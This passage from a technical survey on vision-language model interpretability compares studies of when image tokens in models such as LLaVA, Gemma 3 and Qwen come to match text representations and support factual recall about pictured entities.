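Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens with text at the language model's input. For each of three LLaVA models, they measured the cosine similarity between 10,000 projector outputs and the model's word embeddings, the vectors it looks up for text tokens. The absolute similarity averaged between 0.06 and 0.08. They conclude that image tokens enter the language model in a space nearly orthogonal to text, and that the early layers therefore can't use them as they use words.

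The average similarity is hard to interpret. A token from a picture of a dog should resemble the embedding of "dog" and perhaps a few related words, but not the tens of thousands of other words in the vocabulary. If the average covers the whole vocabulary, as it appears to, it would be low even for perfectly aligned image tokens. It is also higher than the chance level of about 0.012, which is the average absolute similarity of two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states. Checking whether the nearest word fits the patch would be a more direct test.

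The same group gives more detailed evidence in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), which uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers have trained one on text for every layer of Google's Gemma 2, and many of the features have a short description of what activates them. The paper examines how well these text features describe image tokens.

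They built a VLM from CLIP and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, froze both and trained only a linear projector between them. Freezing the language model matters because the dictionaries then still describe it accurately. At each layer ℓ they measured the reconstruction error over the N image tokens:

E(ℓ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖h(i, ℓ) − SAE_ℓ(h(i, ℓ))‖²

SAE_ℓ(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the state h. A low error means that the features learned from text account for most of what the image token contains. Venhoff and colleagues also counted how many features each token activated, and had GPT-4o judge whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched something in the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that image representations become fully mapped onto language features only at around that layer.

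This avoids the logit lens's bias because each layer has its own dictionary, but it introduces another bias. The dictionary for layer 2 describes text as it looks at layer 2, so it would poorly fit an image token that already resembles text from layer 16. The error also grows with the length of the vector, and image tokens often have much longer vectors than text tokens, so some of the high error in early layers could reflect length rather than content. Because the language model never adapted to images, the result may not carry over to models whose developers trained both parts together.

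### Evidence for early alignment

In 2026, three studies found that image tokens correspond to language much earlier. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, compared each image token h with the input embedding e_w of every token w in the vocabulary:

cos(h, e_w) = (h · e_w) / (‖h‖ ‖e_w‖)

They call this method EmbedLens. They tested it on photographs with labelled objects by checking whether an object's label was among the five words nearest to any image token. In shallow and middle layers, EmbedLens found more labels than the logit lens did in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and a Qwen2.5-VL model.

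The criterion is generous, since taking the five nearest words for each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens gives up to 2,880 words per photograph. Fan and colleagues also made a stricter count, using only the tokens inside the box around the object. About 2 percent of these had the right label among their five nearest words at the input, rising to about 10 percent after layer 7. The early signal is real but sparse, and most tokens on a dog don't have "dog" among their nearest words at any layer.

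This is partly because many image tokens contain almost nothing specific to the picture. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent are nearly the same for every photograph. Removing the largest group of these, about 30 percent of all tokens, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on general benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

For a richer comparison, *LatentLens* ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers. It then looked for the stored states nearest to each image token. A patch showing a clock tower, for example, may lie closest to the state for "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five nearest words fitted the patch.

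Averaged over 15 VLMs and all layers, 68 percent of image tokens passed, compared with 32 percent using the nearest input embeddings and 24 percent using the logit lens. In the nine models where the researchers had trained only the projector, between 60 and 85 percent of image tokens passed in almost every layer, including the input. This also held when the vision encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images without any text.

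The judge also accepted words for related concepts or for something elsewhere in the picture, so 68 percent isn't the rate of correct identification. But it applied the same standard to all three methods, so the comparison between them is fairly reliable. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test whether the language model uses what the method reveals.

### Synthesising a picture from a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked in the opposite direction, from a word to a picture:

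1. They ran a word such as "Jupiter" through Gemma 3 4B, took its hidden state at one layer, and subtracted the average state of 100 other words. The remainder is a direction that stands for what is particular to Jupiter.
2. They started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until its image tokens at the same layer pointed in that direction. They had first subtracted the average state for a grey image.
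3. They showed the result to GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, and asked what it depicted.

If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter in the optimised image, the direction taken from the word must have contained information about how Jupiter looks. Optimisation can also produce patterns that score well on the model but look like noise to people and other models. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues built the image from components at many resolutions, shifted it at random, and added noise during the optimisation.

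The tests covered more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70 percent of the seasons, half of the activities and 30 percent of the celebrities. Of ten famous people, it recognised almost none at any layer.

The scores depend heavily on whether the question hints at the category. GPT-5 was given such hints, as in "What animal is in the image?", and without them only the animals were reliably recognisable. Many of the images contained writing that described the concept instead of a picture of it. This shows that the model links written words in images to language from the first layer, but it also means the recognition rate for animals doesn't measure only how well the model connects a word with an animal's appearance.

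The failure with famous people isn't evidence that identities become available later than categories, because it has several possible explanations that the experiment can't separate. A successful image proves that the word and the picture correspond at that layer, but a failed one may mean only that the optimisation didn't find an image that existed, as Wybitul and colleagues point out. A likeness depends on small differences between faces, which may be harder to produce from a grey square than the outline of an elephant. GPT-5 may also decline to name a real person from a face. And Gemma 3 4B may represent people in its image tokens very differently from how it represents their names.

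The results for the middle layers show the same limitation. At layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3, the images became unrecognisable for nearly every category, but not in InternVL3-8B. Similarity is probably a poor target for the optimisation in those layers, since Gemma 3 is unlikely to lose the connection between the word "elephant" and pictures of elephants at layer 15 and partly regain it at layer 25. In a separate test, Wybitul and colleagues compared the words "apple" and "orange" with photographs of the fruits. In Gemma 3's middle layers, both words were more similar to white noise than to any of the photographs.

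### Why the methods disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each method compares the image tokens with.

| Method | What it compares image tokens at layer ℓ with | Where it finds a match |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (Neo and colleagues) | The output layer | Best at about layer 26 of 33 in LLaVA-1.5 |
| Sparse autoencoders (Venhoff and colleagues) | Text features at the same layer | From about layer 18 of 26 |
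| Nearest input embedding (Fan and colleagues) | Words before any processing | A few tokens at the input, more after layer 7 |
| Nearest text state (*LatentLens*) | Words in captions, at eight layers | Most tokens, from the input onwards |
| Image synthesis (Wybitul and colleagues) | A word at the same layer, minus an average | From layer 1 for some categories in Gemma 3 4B |

The most useful clue comes from *LatentLens*, which found that image tokens in the first layers, and even at the input, were most similar to hidden states of text from the middle layers. With OLMo-7B and SigLIP, most of the nearest text states for image tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, regardless of the image token's layer. One would expect this if the projector's output is closer to a word's meaning in context than to its entry in the vocabulary.

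That finding explains several of the apparent contradictions. Image tokens can be far from the input embeddings and from text at their own layer, as both studies by Venhoff and colleagues found, and still closely match text at a deeper layer. The sparse autoencoders would start to fit the image tokens at that deeper layer.

This explanation doesn't account for the synthesised images, because that method compares words and pictures at the same layer and still finds a match at layer 1. The subtraction of averages may explain the difference. Every image token may contain a large component that marks it as part of an image and a smaller one for what it shows. A direct comparison with text would then mostly reflect the large component. Subtracting an average image and an average word would remove that component and leave the part that distinguishes an elephant from a giraffe.

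A November 2026 correction to *LatentLens* supports this. In three of the VLMs, the share of interpretable tokens had dropped sharply in some layers because a few text states were nearest to most image tokens, regardless of the picture. When the researchers rescaled image and text states separately, using each group's own averages, the share stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent in every layer.

The resemblance between image tokens and middle-layer text could affect recall. The MLPs that enrich a written name in the early layers were trained on the hidden states that occur in those layers. They may not activate for an image token that resembles text from layer 8 or 16, even if it encodes the right person. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that the image tokens skipped the lowest layers and entered at layer 5. The average score on general benchmarks was 53.3, against 52.7 for the normal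 model, so the lowest layers seem to do little for image tokens on those tasks. When the tokens entered at layer 10, the score fell to 51.3. However, the benchmarks didn't test recall of facts about particular people, and in the freezing experiment the early layers did help this model name entities.

None of these comparisons shows alignment for individuals. The object labels are words such as "dog", and the captions describe everyday scenes, so the nearest text for a photograph of Robin Williams would probably be the word "man" in some caption. A token could encode Williams precisely and still be matched to "man".

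### Readable without resembling words

Image tokens can be useful to the model without resembling text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on LLaVA-NeXT-7B to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet classes a photograph belonged to. The input was the average of the hidden states over all image positions at one layer. This method doesn't require the hidden states to resemble words, because the probe learns from labelled examples where they encode the class.

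Throughout the language model, the probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the outputs of dedicated image models, so the category is present at the image positions from the early layers on.

To test whether the model uses this information, Rajaram and colleagues took the average hidden state for images of one class, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to every image token. When they shifted the hidden states for a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. These changes had the most effect in early and middle layers.

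They then built the same kind of vector from the class names, using either the names' entries in the output layer or their hidden states at the same layer. These vectors worked no better than random ones. So at that depth, LLaVA-NeXT-7B represents a pictured pizza in a form that its later processing can use but that isn't interchangeable with its representation of the word "pizza". Rajaram and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on images and text together. Human raters found that features with the same meaning in images and text became more common in deeper layers.

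Rajaram and colleagues also set all the image tokens to zero from a given layer onward. Doing this after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, so they take layer 12 as the point by which the information has moved to the text. The text positions may hold enough for a fluent description by then, but the entity's identity probably arrives later. A coherent description can still be wrong or vague, and when Cohen and colleagues switched photographs at layer 14 of a related model, its answer matched the new photograph every time.

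### Probing the question's tokens

The classifiers that Venhoff and colleagues trained on the question's tokens, to tell 50 ImageNet classes apart, were linear probes too. They used 2,500 photographs, and GPT-4.1 wrote a factual question for each. If Q is the set of positions that hold the question, the probe at each layer received the average

x̄(ℓ) = (1/|Q|) · Σₜ h(t, ℓ), summed over t in Q

and predicted the class c with the highest score w_c · x̄(ℓ) + b_c. The weights w_c and b_c were learned separately for each layer from 20 percent of the photographs, and the other 80 percent served as the test. Random guessing would be right about 2 percent of the time.

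In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, decoding accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high in every layer. The three LLaVA models had lost far more accuracy in recalling facts than the other two when a picture of the entity replaced its name. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the LLaVA models form a representation of the entity too late for the MLPs that recall facts to use it, and that the other two models form one almost immediately.

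The pattern fits the knockout results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the information needed for a name leaves the image tokens mainly between layers 15 and 20. But the labels are categories, and a model could pass the category "dog" to the question tokens in layer 2 and the information that distinguishes one actor from another in layer 18. High scores in Gemma 3 12B's early layers therefore don't show that the question tokens already hold an individual's identity in those layers.

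### What else could produce the probe scores

The questions may reveal the class, because GPT-4.1 received the class name when it wrote each one. For example, if the photograph shows a violin and the question asks how many strings the instrument has, the word "instrument" excludes most of the 50 classes, and a probe could learn this from the text alone.

Such leakage can't easily explain the difference between the models. If the question's words alone revealed the class, the probes should also have done well in the early layers of the LLaVA models, which read the same kind of question. The probes did poorly there, which suggests that the words reveal little at that depth, unless Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL encode them in a way that makes the clues much easier for a probe to extract.

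Leakage could still account for part of the rise in accuracy in later layers. A language model combines clues in the text across layers, and by the middle of the network it may have inferred from "instrument" and "strings" that the entity is a violin. Accuracy would then rise with depth even if no information arrived from the image.

Running the same questions without the photographs and retraining the probes on those runs would measure this effect at every layer. Venhoff and colleagues describe no such control for their probes, but *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a similar one for a different question. The researchers preceded the image with text that made some of the pictured objects the target of a task, and trained probes on the image tokens to tell targets from other objects. Accuracy rose from about 50 percent, which is chance,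 to a peak in the middle to late layers. When they removed the text or replaced it with text that didn't set the task, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent in every layer, so the signal must have come from the task.

Averaging hidden states over the question tokens also adds uncertainty. Kim and colleagues found that, when a model names an object in one word, the image information goes to the last few tokens of the prompt. If only two of twenty tokens hold the category, averaging dilutes it tenfold, and the probe may miss it. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) compares probes at different positions for the information needed to answer questions about documents, where guessing would score 50 percent. In most models and tasks, probes on the image tokens stayed near that level. Probes on the text tokens often did best in the early layers and worse near the end, while probes on the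 last token did badly at first and much better in the upper layers. The choice of position can therefore affect whether the information seems to appear early, late or hardly at all.

The amount of training data may also matter. Each probe had 500 training photographs (20 percent of 2,500), or about ten per class, while a hidden state has several thousand dimensions. With so few examples, a probe can fit the training photographs perfectly and still do badly on new ones. A poor score may therefore mean that ten examples are too few to learn the category, even if the hidden state contains it. The change in score across layers is more reliable than the scores themselves, because every layer of a model had the same amount of data.

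### Present at the image before it reaches the question

The probes on question tokens are compatible with the evidence that LLaVA's image tokens encode what they show from the start, because the two results concern different positions. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Rajaram and colleagues could read the category from the image tokens in every part of the language model. In three other LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues could read it from the question's tokens only from the middle layers on. The straightforward interpretation is that the image tokens carry the category early, and the model transfers it to the question tokens later.

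The comparison isn't exact because the two groups used different models, different numbers of classes and probably different amounts of training data. Running both kinds of probe in one model, on the same photographs, would settle the question for categories. For individuals, the freezing experiment shows that the identity can be present early, but it doesn't show when the model reads it.

This changes what "late entity resolution" means in the LLaVA models. If the image tokens lacked the identity until the middle layers, a better vision encoder or projector might fix the delay. But if they hold it from the start, at least for some entities, the delay comes from moving it to the text or converting it into a form that later layers can use. The decoding studies can't distinguish between these two causes, because a probe on the question's tokens would score low in either case.

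The early scores in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest that the category reaches the question within the first few layers. However, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) cautions that probe accuracy shows that information is "linearly available, not that the model uses it". In Qwen3-VL-4B, a later Qwen model, Salazar and colleagues found that the query tokens held enough information to identify an object, but the model's answer followed the image tokens. A probe on those query tokens could therefore have scored well without showing how the model reached its answer.

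A better probe for individual identity would be simple to build. An experimenter could show a model several photographs of each of 50 celebrities and always ask the same question, such as "Who is the spouse of the person in this image?" Because the wording would never change, the probe could not use the text to tell the celebrities apart. Choosing celebrities of the same sex and similar age would keep the probe from succeeding by detecting only broad categories such as sex or age. Separate probes for the image tokens, the word "person" and the end of the prompt would then show the first layer at which identity can be decoded from each.

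## How architecture and training change the timing

Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether the five models in their probing experiments recall facts about a pictured entity with the same components that a language model uses for a written name. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-MORE, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. The test used attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much each attention and MLP block contributes to an answer.

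### How attribution patching works

For each model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that it had answered correctly, and followed these steps:

1. They ran the model on the normal input (the clean run).
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the input vectors that identify the entity (the corrupted run). In a language model these were the tokens of the name, and in a VLM they were the image tokens.
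3. They measured how far the noise had shifted the next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence L between the two runs.
4. They computed the gradient of L with respect to every block's output in the corrupted run. The gradient gives the rate at which L would change if that output changed slightly.
5. They multiplied the gradient by the difference between the block's clean and corrupted outputs.

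For one block at token t, the score sums over the dimensions d of the block's output:

a(t) = | Σ_d G(t, d) · (H_clean(t, d) − H_corr(t, d)) |

The sum inside the bars estimates how much restoring the clean output in the corrupted run would change L. Suppose a block's output has two dimensions, with clean values (3, 1), corrupted values (1, 1) and gradient (−0.4, 0.7). The sum is −0.4 · 2 + 0.7 · 0 = −0.8, so restoring this output should lower L by about 0.8.

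Meng and colleagues restored states one at a time. Doing the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B would take about 38,000 runs per question, because the model has 32 layers with two blocks each and roughly 600 positions. Attribution patching needs only the clean and corrupted runs and one backward pass. But it assumes that L changes linearly, which may be wrong when the clean and corrupted outputs are far apart. Taking the absolute value also hides whether restoring a block would improve the answer or make it worse.

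Venhoff and colleagues adjusted the noise for each model to bring L as close as possible to 2, enough to change the answer without reducing the output to nonsense. The noise multiplier was 6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2 for Gemma 3 12B and 1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For LLaVA, the calculation failed at anything above 2.

### Two sites for a name, one for a picture in LLaVA

In every language model tested, the high scores were at the entity's name in the early layers and at the last token in the middle-to-late layers. Both sites included attention and MLP blocks, and together they match the factual-recall circuit for text.

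When a picture replaced the name, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still had both sites, but the early one was now at the image tokens. The three LLaVA models had only the site at the last token. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that Gemma and Qwen process pictured and named entities through much the same pathway, while the LLaVA models bypass the early layers that recall facts.

In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MLPs may enrich a pictured entity at the image tokens. Venhoff and colleagues scored the question's tokens separately and report no enrichment site among them, although their probes could read the category from those tokens. That would fit Salazar and colleagues' finding that query tokens can hold information that the answer doesn't depend on.

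The early site could also reflect recognition instead of recall. Noise on the image tokens damages all the model's information about the picture, so a block that helps to recognise Robin Williams's face would score highly whether or not it retrieves facts about him. Repeating the test with questions about visible details, such as the colour of his tie, would help to separate the two. If the early site were just as strong for these questions, it would probably reflect general visual processing.

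The early layers of the LLaVA models may still do useful work on the image tokens, even though these models show no early site. In the freezing experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B named more entities with each additional layer of image processing. Many small contributions across 576 tokens could produce that improvement without any block getting a high score. But spreading over many tokens can't fully explain the difference between models, because Gemma 3 spreads a picture over 256 tokens and its early site is visible.

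The test used only correct answers, so the LLaVA models must have recalled these facts without a strong contribution from the early blocks, presumably using MLPs in the upper layers at the last token. The late route therefore works for some facts. Attribution patching doesn't show why these models fail on other questions, so Venhoff and colleagues used other interventions to study those failures.

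### An apparent conflict about LLaVA's early layers

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They report that LLaVA retrieves facts for questions about images mainly in its early layers. They had first tried adding noise to the image tokens, along with the words that refer to the picture, but with so many corrupted tokens they couldn't recover a useful trace. So they left the image alone and changed the question:

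1. In the clean run, the model saw the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", and they recorded the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they kept the photograph but replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored runs, they kept the changed wording but copied back the clean outputs of the MLP or attention blocks in one or a few neighbouring layers.

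In LLaVA-7B, restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 recovered much of the correct answer's probability, and restoring a single layer could be enough. In the language model LLaVA is built on, the corresponding layers for written questions were 4 to 7, and a significant effect required restoring at least five layers together.

The two studies corrupted different tokens, and their results are compatible. In the corrupted run, LLaVA receives the written name "Taj Mahal", which its early MLPs should enrich as they would in a text-only model. Facts about the Taj Mahal then compete with what the photograph shows. Restoring the early MLP outputs removes those facts, and the model can answer from the photograph again. The experiment therefore shows that LLaVA's early MLPs respond to written names, as Venhoff and colleagues also assume, but not that the identity of the pictured building passes through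 them.

Basu and colleagues report a possible early route from the image. In LLaVA's first attention layer, most of the image's contribution to the referring words came from roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens. They suggest that these tokens summarise the picture. In a grid of 24 by 24 patches, however, the last 36 tokens cover only the bottom row and a half, where a face or the top of a tower seldom appears. The language model cannot gather information in these tokens before its first layer, so any summary would have to come from CLIP. These tokens are also the nearest to the question, which alone may explain why the text attends to them. And LLaVA-1.5-7B could still name LeBron James when Cohen and colleagues blocked the text's access to the image in the first ten layers.

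Referring words such as "this building" contributed most to the last token in layers 16 and 17, and contributed more when the answer was right. The identity could be travelling through these words to the end of the prompt, at about the depth where names leave the image tokens. The evidence for this is weak, because the size of the contribution predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.76 for the model's own confidence.

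Basu and colleagues also edited an early MLP so that its output at the last referring word led to a new answer. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, or 0.76 when they reworded the question. Editing early layers worked better than editing later ones. They checked for side effects with questions from other datasets, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percent. Asking the same question about a different building would have been a more revealing check. If the hidden state at "this building" in layers 1 to 4 hardly depends on the picture, the edited model would give the new answer for any building.

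### Image tokens in the sequence or features injected by layer

Published models usually differ in data, size and design all at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this problem by training their own models for *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*. They used the same vision encoder, language models and data, and varied only how the image enters the language model.

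The first design puts image tokens in the sequence, as LLaVA does. The second adds cross-attention, with a gate that controls how much image information enters the text's hidden states h at layer ℓ:

h + tanh(α_ℓ) · CrossAttention(h, Z_ℓ)

Z_ℓ is the encoder's output after a projector specific to layer ℓ. The gate α_ℓ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the original language model. The third design appends Z_ℓ to the positions that the text can attend to in the model's existing attention layers, without adding attention blocks. In both injected designs, the image features never pass through the language model's MLPs.

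Image tokens in the sequence changed smoothly from layer to layer. In a projection of the hidden states onto their three main directions of variation, these tokens gradually merged with the text tokens and shared a space with them by the final layers. Injected features stayed separate from text at every depth. Three directions capture only the largest differences, so a smaller component that encodes what the picture shows could match text much earlier, as the decoding studies suggest.

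The design with image tokens in the sequence scored best overall on general benchmarks, the third design came close, and gated cross-attention was well behind. The gaps were widest for reading text in images and for video. Suharitdamrong and colleagues note that they trained every design for the same number of passes through the data, so the first design used more computation.

They didn't test recognition of individuals, which an injected design could help or hinder. In an injected design, the text tokens can read the encoder's output from the first injection onward. If that output already identifies Robin Williams, his identity could reach the question tokens early, leaving most of the MLPs available to recall facts about him. But if the language model has to process the image further before it can identify him, as seems true for many entities in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an injected design has no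 image positions where that processing can happen.

### What is known about cross-attention models

Llama 3.2 Vision is the main cross-attention model that researchers have examined. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), its cross-attention layers are spread evenly through the language model and use features joined from several layers of the vision encoder. The paper also tests LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which use only the final layer of their vision encoders.

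Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant causal evidence in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They asked five models whether an object was in a picture, choosing absent objects that often appear in such scenes. They added noise to the image features, restored one attention or MLP block at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then looked for blocks whose effect differed between questions the model got right and questions where it reported an absent object.

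In Llama 3.2 Vision, the cross-attention block in layer 3 was the block most strongly associated with correct answers. Only eight of the model's 40 layers have cross-attention, and they are spread out, so this is probably the first. Information about objects in the picture can therefore enter the text positions very early and affect the answer.

Across all five models, however, the blocks associated with right answers were mostly in the middle and later layers. The five included Qwen3-VL-8B and a LLaVA model, although related models differed sharply in Venhoff and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues selected blocks by how much their effect differed between right and wrong answers. A block that supplies the same visual information in both cases would not be selected, however important it was.

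Together, these results are still weak evidence about identity. Reporting whether a dog is present requires only a category. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) finds that the same image features attract attention in successive cross-attention layers, but attention weights don't show what information those features pass on. Venhoff and colleagues included Llama 3.2 Vision in their benchmark, where it scored 5 points lower with pictures, but they didn't patch or probe it. If its text positions do receive the identity from layer 3, that evidently isn't enough to prevent the drop.

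### Features that enter at several depths

Some recent models put image tokens in the sequence and also add more visual features in the first few language-model layers. This design is named after DeepStack, the model that introduced it, which adds higher-resolution views of the picture in the first four layers. Qwen3-VL adds features from intermediate layers of its vision encoder to the outputs of the first three language-model layers.

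Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, gave these inputs conflicting pictures to test which one determines the answer. In each of 64 photographs, they changed a red object to blue, either only in the image tokens at the input or only in the features added later, and asked for the object's colour.

| Model | Answers that changed when only the input showed blue | Answers that changed when only the later features showed blue |
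|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 0% |
| Original DeepStack model | 5% | 63% |

Two models with the same basic design thus rely on opposite inputs. Du and colleagues can't say why, because the models also differ in their features, projectors and training. The higher resolution of DeepStack's later features is one plausible reason.

Qwen3-VL's later features can affect its answers. In a test with striped shapes, Qwen3-VL-32B followed conflicting later features in 20 percent of cases when the input image was sharp and in 81 percent when it was slightly blurred. On ordinary questions about objects' attributes, however, removing the later features barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, which went from 72.5 to 72.2 percent. Removing the image tokens at the input lowered it to 54.5 percent.

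When Qwen3-VL answers a question about colour, it relies mainly on the same kind of input as LLaVA. If it also resolves identities early, the added features are probably not the main reason, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the early site without them. Identity might depend more on the added features than colour does, since small details can distinguish one face from another, but Du and colleagues didn't test this.

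### Models that also generate images

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) uses "native" more strictly than Venhoff and colleagues do. The term covers only models that can generate both images and text and were trained on both from scratch, without a pretrained language model or a CLIP-style encoder. Gemma 3 would not qualify. The paper's two examples are Chameleon and Emu3, which convert a picture into discrete codes that mainly represent local visual features.

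In these models, most information about the picture reaches the text through a single token that marks the end of the image. Serra and colleagues gave the models photographs of animals followed by "This animal is a", and blocked the text from attending either to this token or to the image tokens. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
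|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Chameleon-7B performed just as well when the text couldn't attend to the image tokens, because the end-of-image token could still attend to them. Emu3 relied less on this token. On general questions about images, blocking the image tokens lowered its performance more than blocking the end-of-image token did.

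To estimate when the transfer happens, Serra and colleagues replaced the token's hidden state with one from a photograph of another animal. This had little effect in the lowest layers, where information from the original picture could still reach the token afterwards. The replacement began to control the answer about 30 percent of the way up the layers, and at best it switched the animal in about 90 percent of cases for Chameleon and 75 percent for Emu3. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a person's name leaves the image tokens later, about 50 to 60 percent of the way up, but a person is also harder to identify than a kind of animal.

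For recalling facts, a single position that collects what the picture shows would resemble the last token of a written name, and MLPs in later layers could enrich it in the same way. None of these experiments tested Chameleon or Emu3 on facts about a pictured individual, so it isn't known whether the MLPs do this.

Serra and colleagues propose that the single route through the end-of-image token arises from training to produce images as well as text, training from scratch, and using an encoder that captures low-level features. Training to produce images can't be sufficient, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images but use many image tokens to pass information to the text. Both started from pretrained language models and use encoders that capture meaning, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the other two proposed causes. Further training can also change the route. When Serra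 and colleagues hid the end-of-image token from the text during fine-tuning, the model learned to pass the information through other tokens and performed almost as well without it. After the same fine-tuning with the token visible, the model still depended on it.

### Which differences could explain early resolution

Only a few of the available comparisons change one factor, or nearly so, and most of them concern categories.

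| Factor changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Cohen and colleagues: LLaVA-MORE with CLIP or SigLIP | Names leave the image tokens at different depths, but the loss on facts is similar |
| Language model | Venhoff and colleagues: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE | None has the early site |
| Projector | *LatentLens*: linear or three-layer | Image tokens match words about equally well |
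| How the image enters | Suharitdamrong and colleagues: in the sequence or injected | Only tokens in the sequence merge with text |
| Access to the end-of-image token | Serra and colleagues: hidden or visible in fine-tuning | The route from image to text changes |

The vision encoder affects what a model can recognise. *LatentLens* paired three encoders with three frozen language models, and captions scored 6.8 out of 10 on average with CLIP or SigLIP but 4.4 with DINOv2, which was trained only on images. In Cohen and colleagues' comparison, however, the encoder with the earlier crossover didn't lead to better recall of facts.

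Training the encoder further doesn't seem necessary either. Gemma 3's developers kept its encoder frozen, as LLaVA's did, and Gemma 3 12B still has the early site. However, it receives images at a much higher resolution than LLaVA does, which could make individuals easier to identify.

Using a projector doesn't explain the delay either, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an adapter model and behaves like Gemma 3. A more complex projector is unlikely to help much. *LatentLens* found no substantial change in how many image tokens matched suitable words when the projector was purely linear, though it didn't test whether those tokens identified particular people.

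Depth is also a poor explanation for the timing. LLaVA-1.5-13B has eight more layers than the 7-billion-parameter version and also lacks the early site, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the early site with only 28 layers. A newer language model isn't enough either, since LLaVA-MORE has one and still resolves entities late. But changing the language model can change what happens at each layer. Liu and colleagues found that the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, which share a design but have different language models, were no more alike layer by layer than unrelated models.

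The remaining explanation is the amount of multimodal training, which Venhoff and colleagues propose as the reason for Qwen2.5-VL's success. Both Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 had far more of it than the LLaVA models. Among the five models they examined internally, this difference perfectly separates the early models from the late ones. However, several other differences do too, including image resolution and the choice of encoder, and none of the comparisons in the table varies the amount of training. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing saved versions of one model from different stages of its multimodal training, preferably using photographs of individuals.

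If more training is the cause, it could work by changing the image tokens or how the early layers respond to them. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) offer a clue in *Beyond the Vocabulary*. They analyzed the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL-8B with independent component analysis, which splits hidden states into statistically independent directions. They counted a direction as object-selective if most of its 100 highest-scoring image tokens showed the same kind of object.

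Object-selective directions were common in the shallow layers of all three models and rarer in the middle. They became common again in the deep layers of LLaVA and Gemma, but not in Qwen, where more directions came to encode a token's location in the picture. Gemma therefore resembles LLaVA more than Qwen, whereas Venhoff and colleagues' experiments group the models differently. The measure is rough, because with 740 directions and 740 photographs, some directions may respond to a single picture. Kitano and colleagues also point out that a drop in the count doesn't prove that the information is gone.

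LLaVA's image tokens seem to contain category information even in the early layers. This makes it more plausible that extensive training teaches the early attention and MLP blocks to use what the image tokens already hold. Gemma 3's encoder was frozen, so the change must lie in the projector or the language model. LLaVA's developers trained those parts too, but on far less data. That may have been enough to teach the model to describe pictures, but not to connect them to the layers where it recalls facts.

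## Supplying the identity in earlier layers or in words

If LLaVA models recall fewer facts from a photograph because of when or how the identity reaches the layers that store facts, supplying the missing step should improve recall. Researchers have tried inserting what a language model retrieves for the written name, moving the image's hidden states from later layers into earlier ones, and having the model write the name before it answers.

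### Three explanations for the lost accuracy

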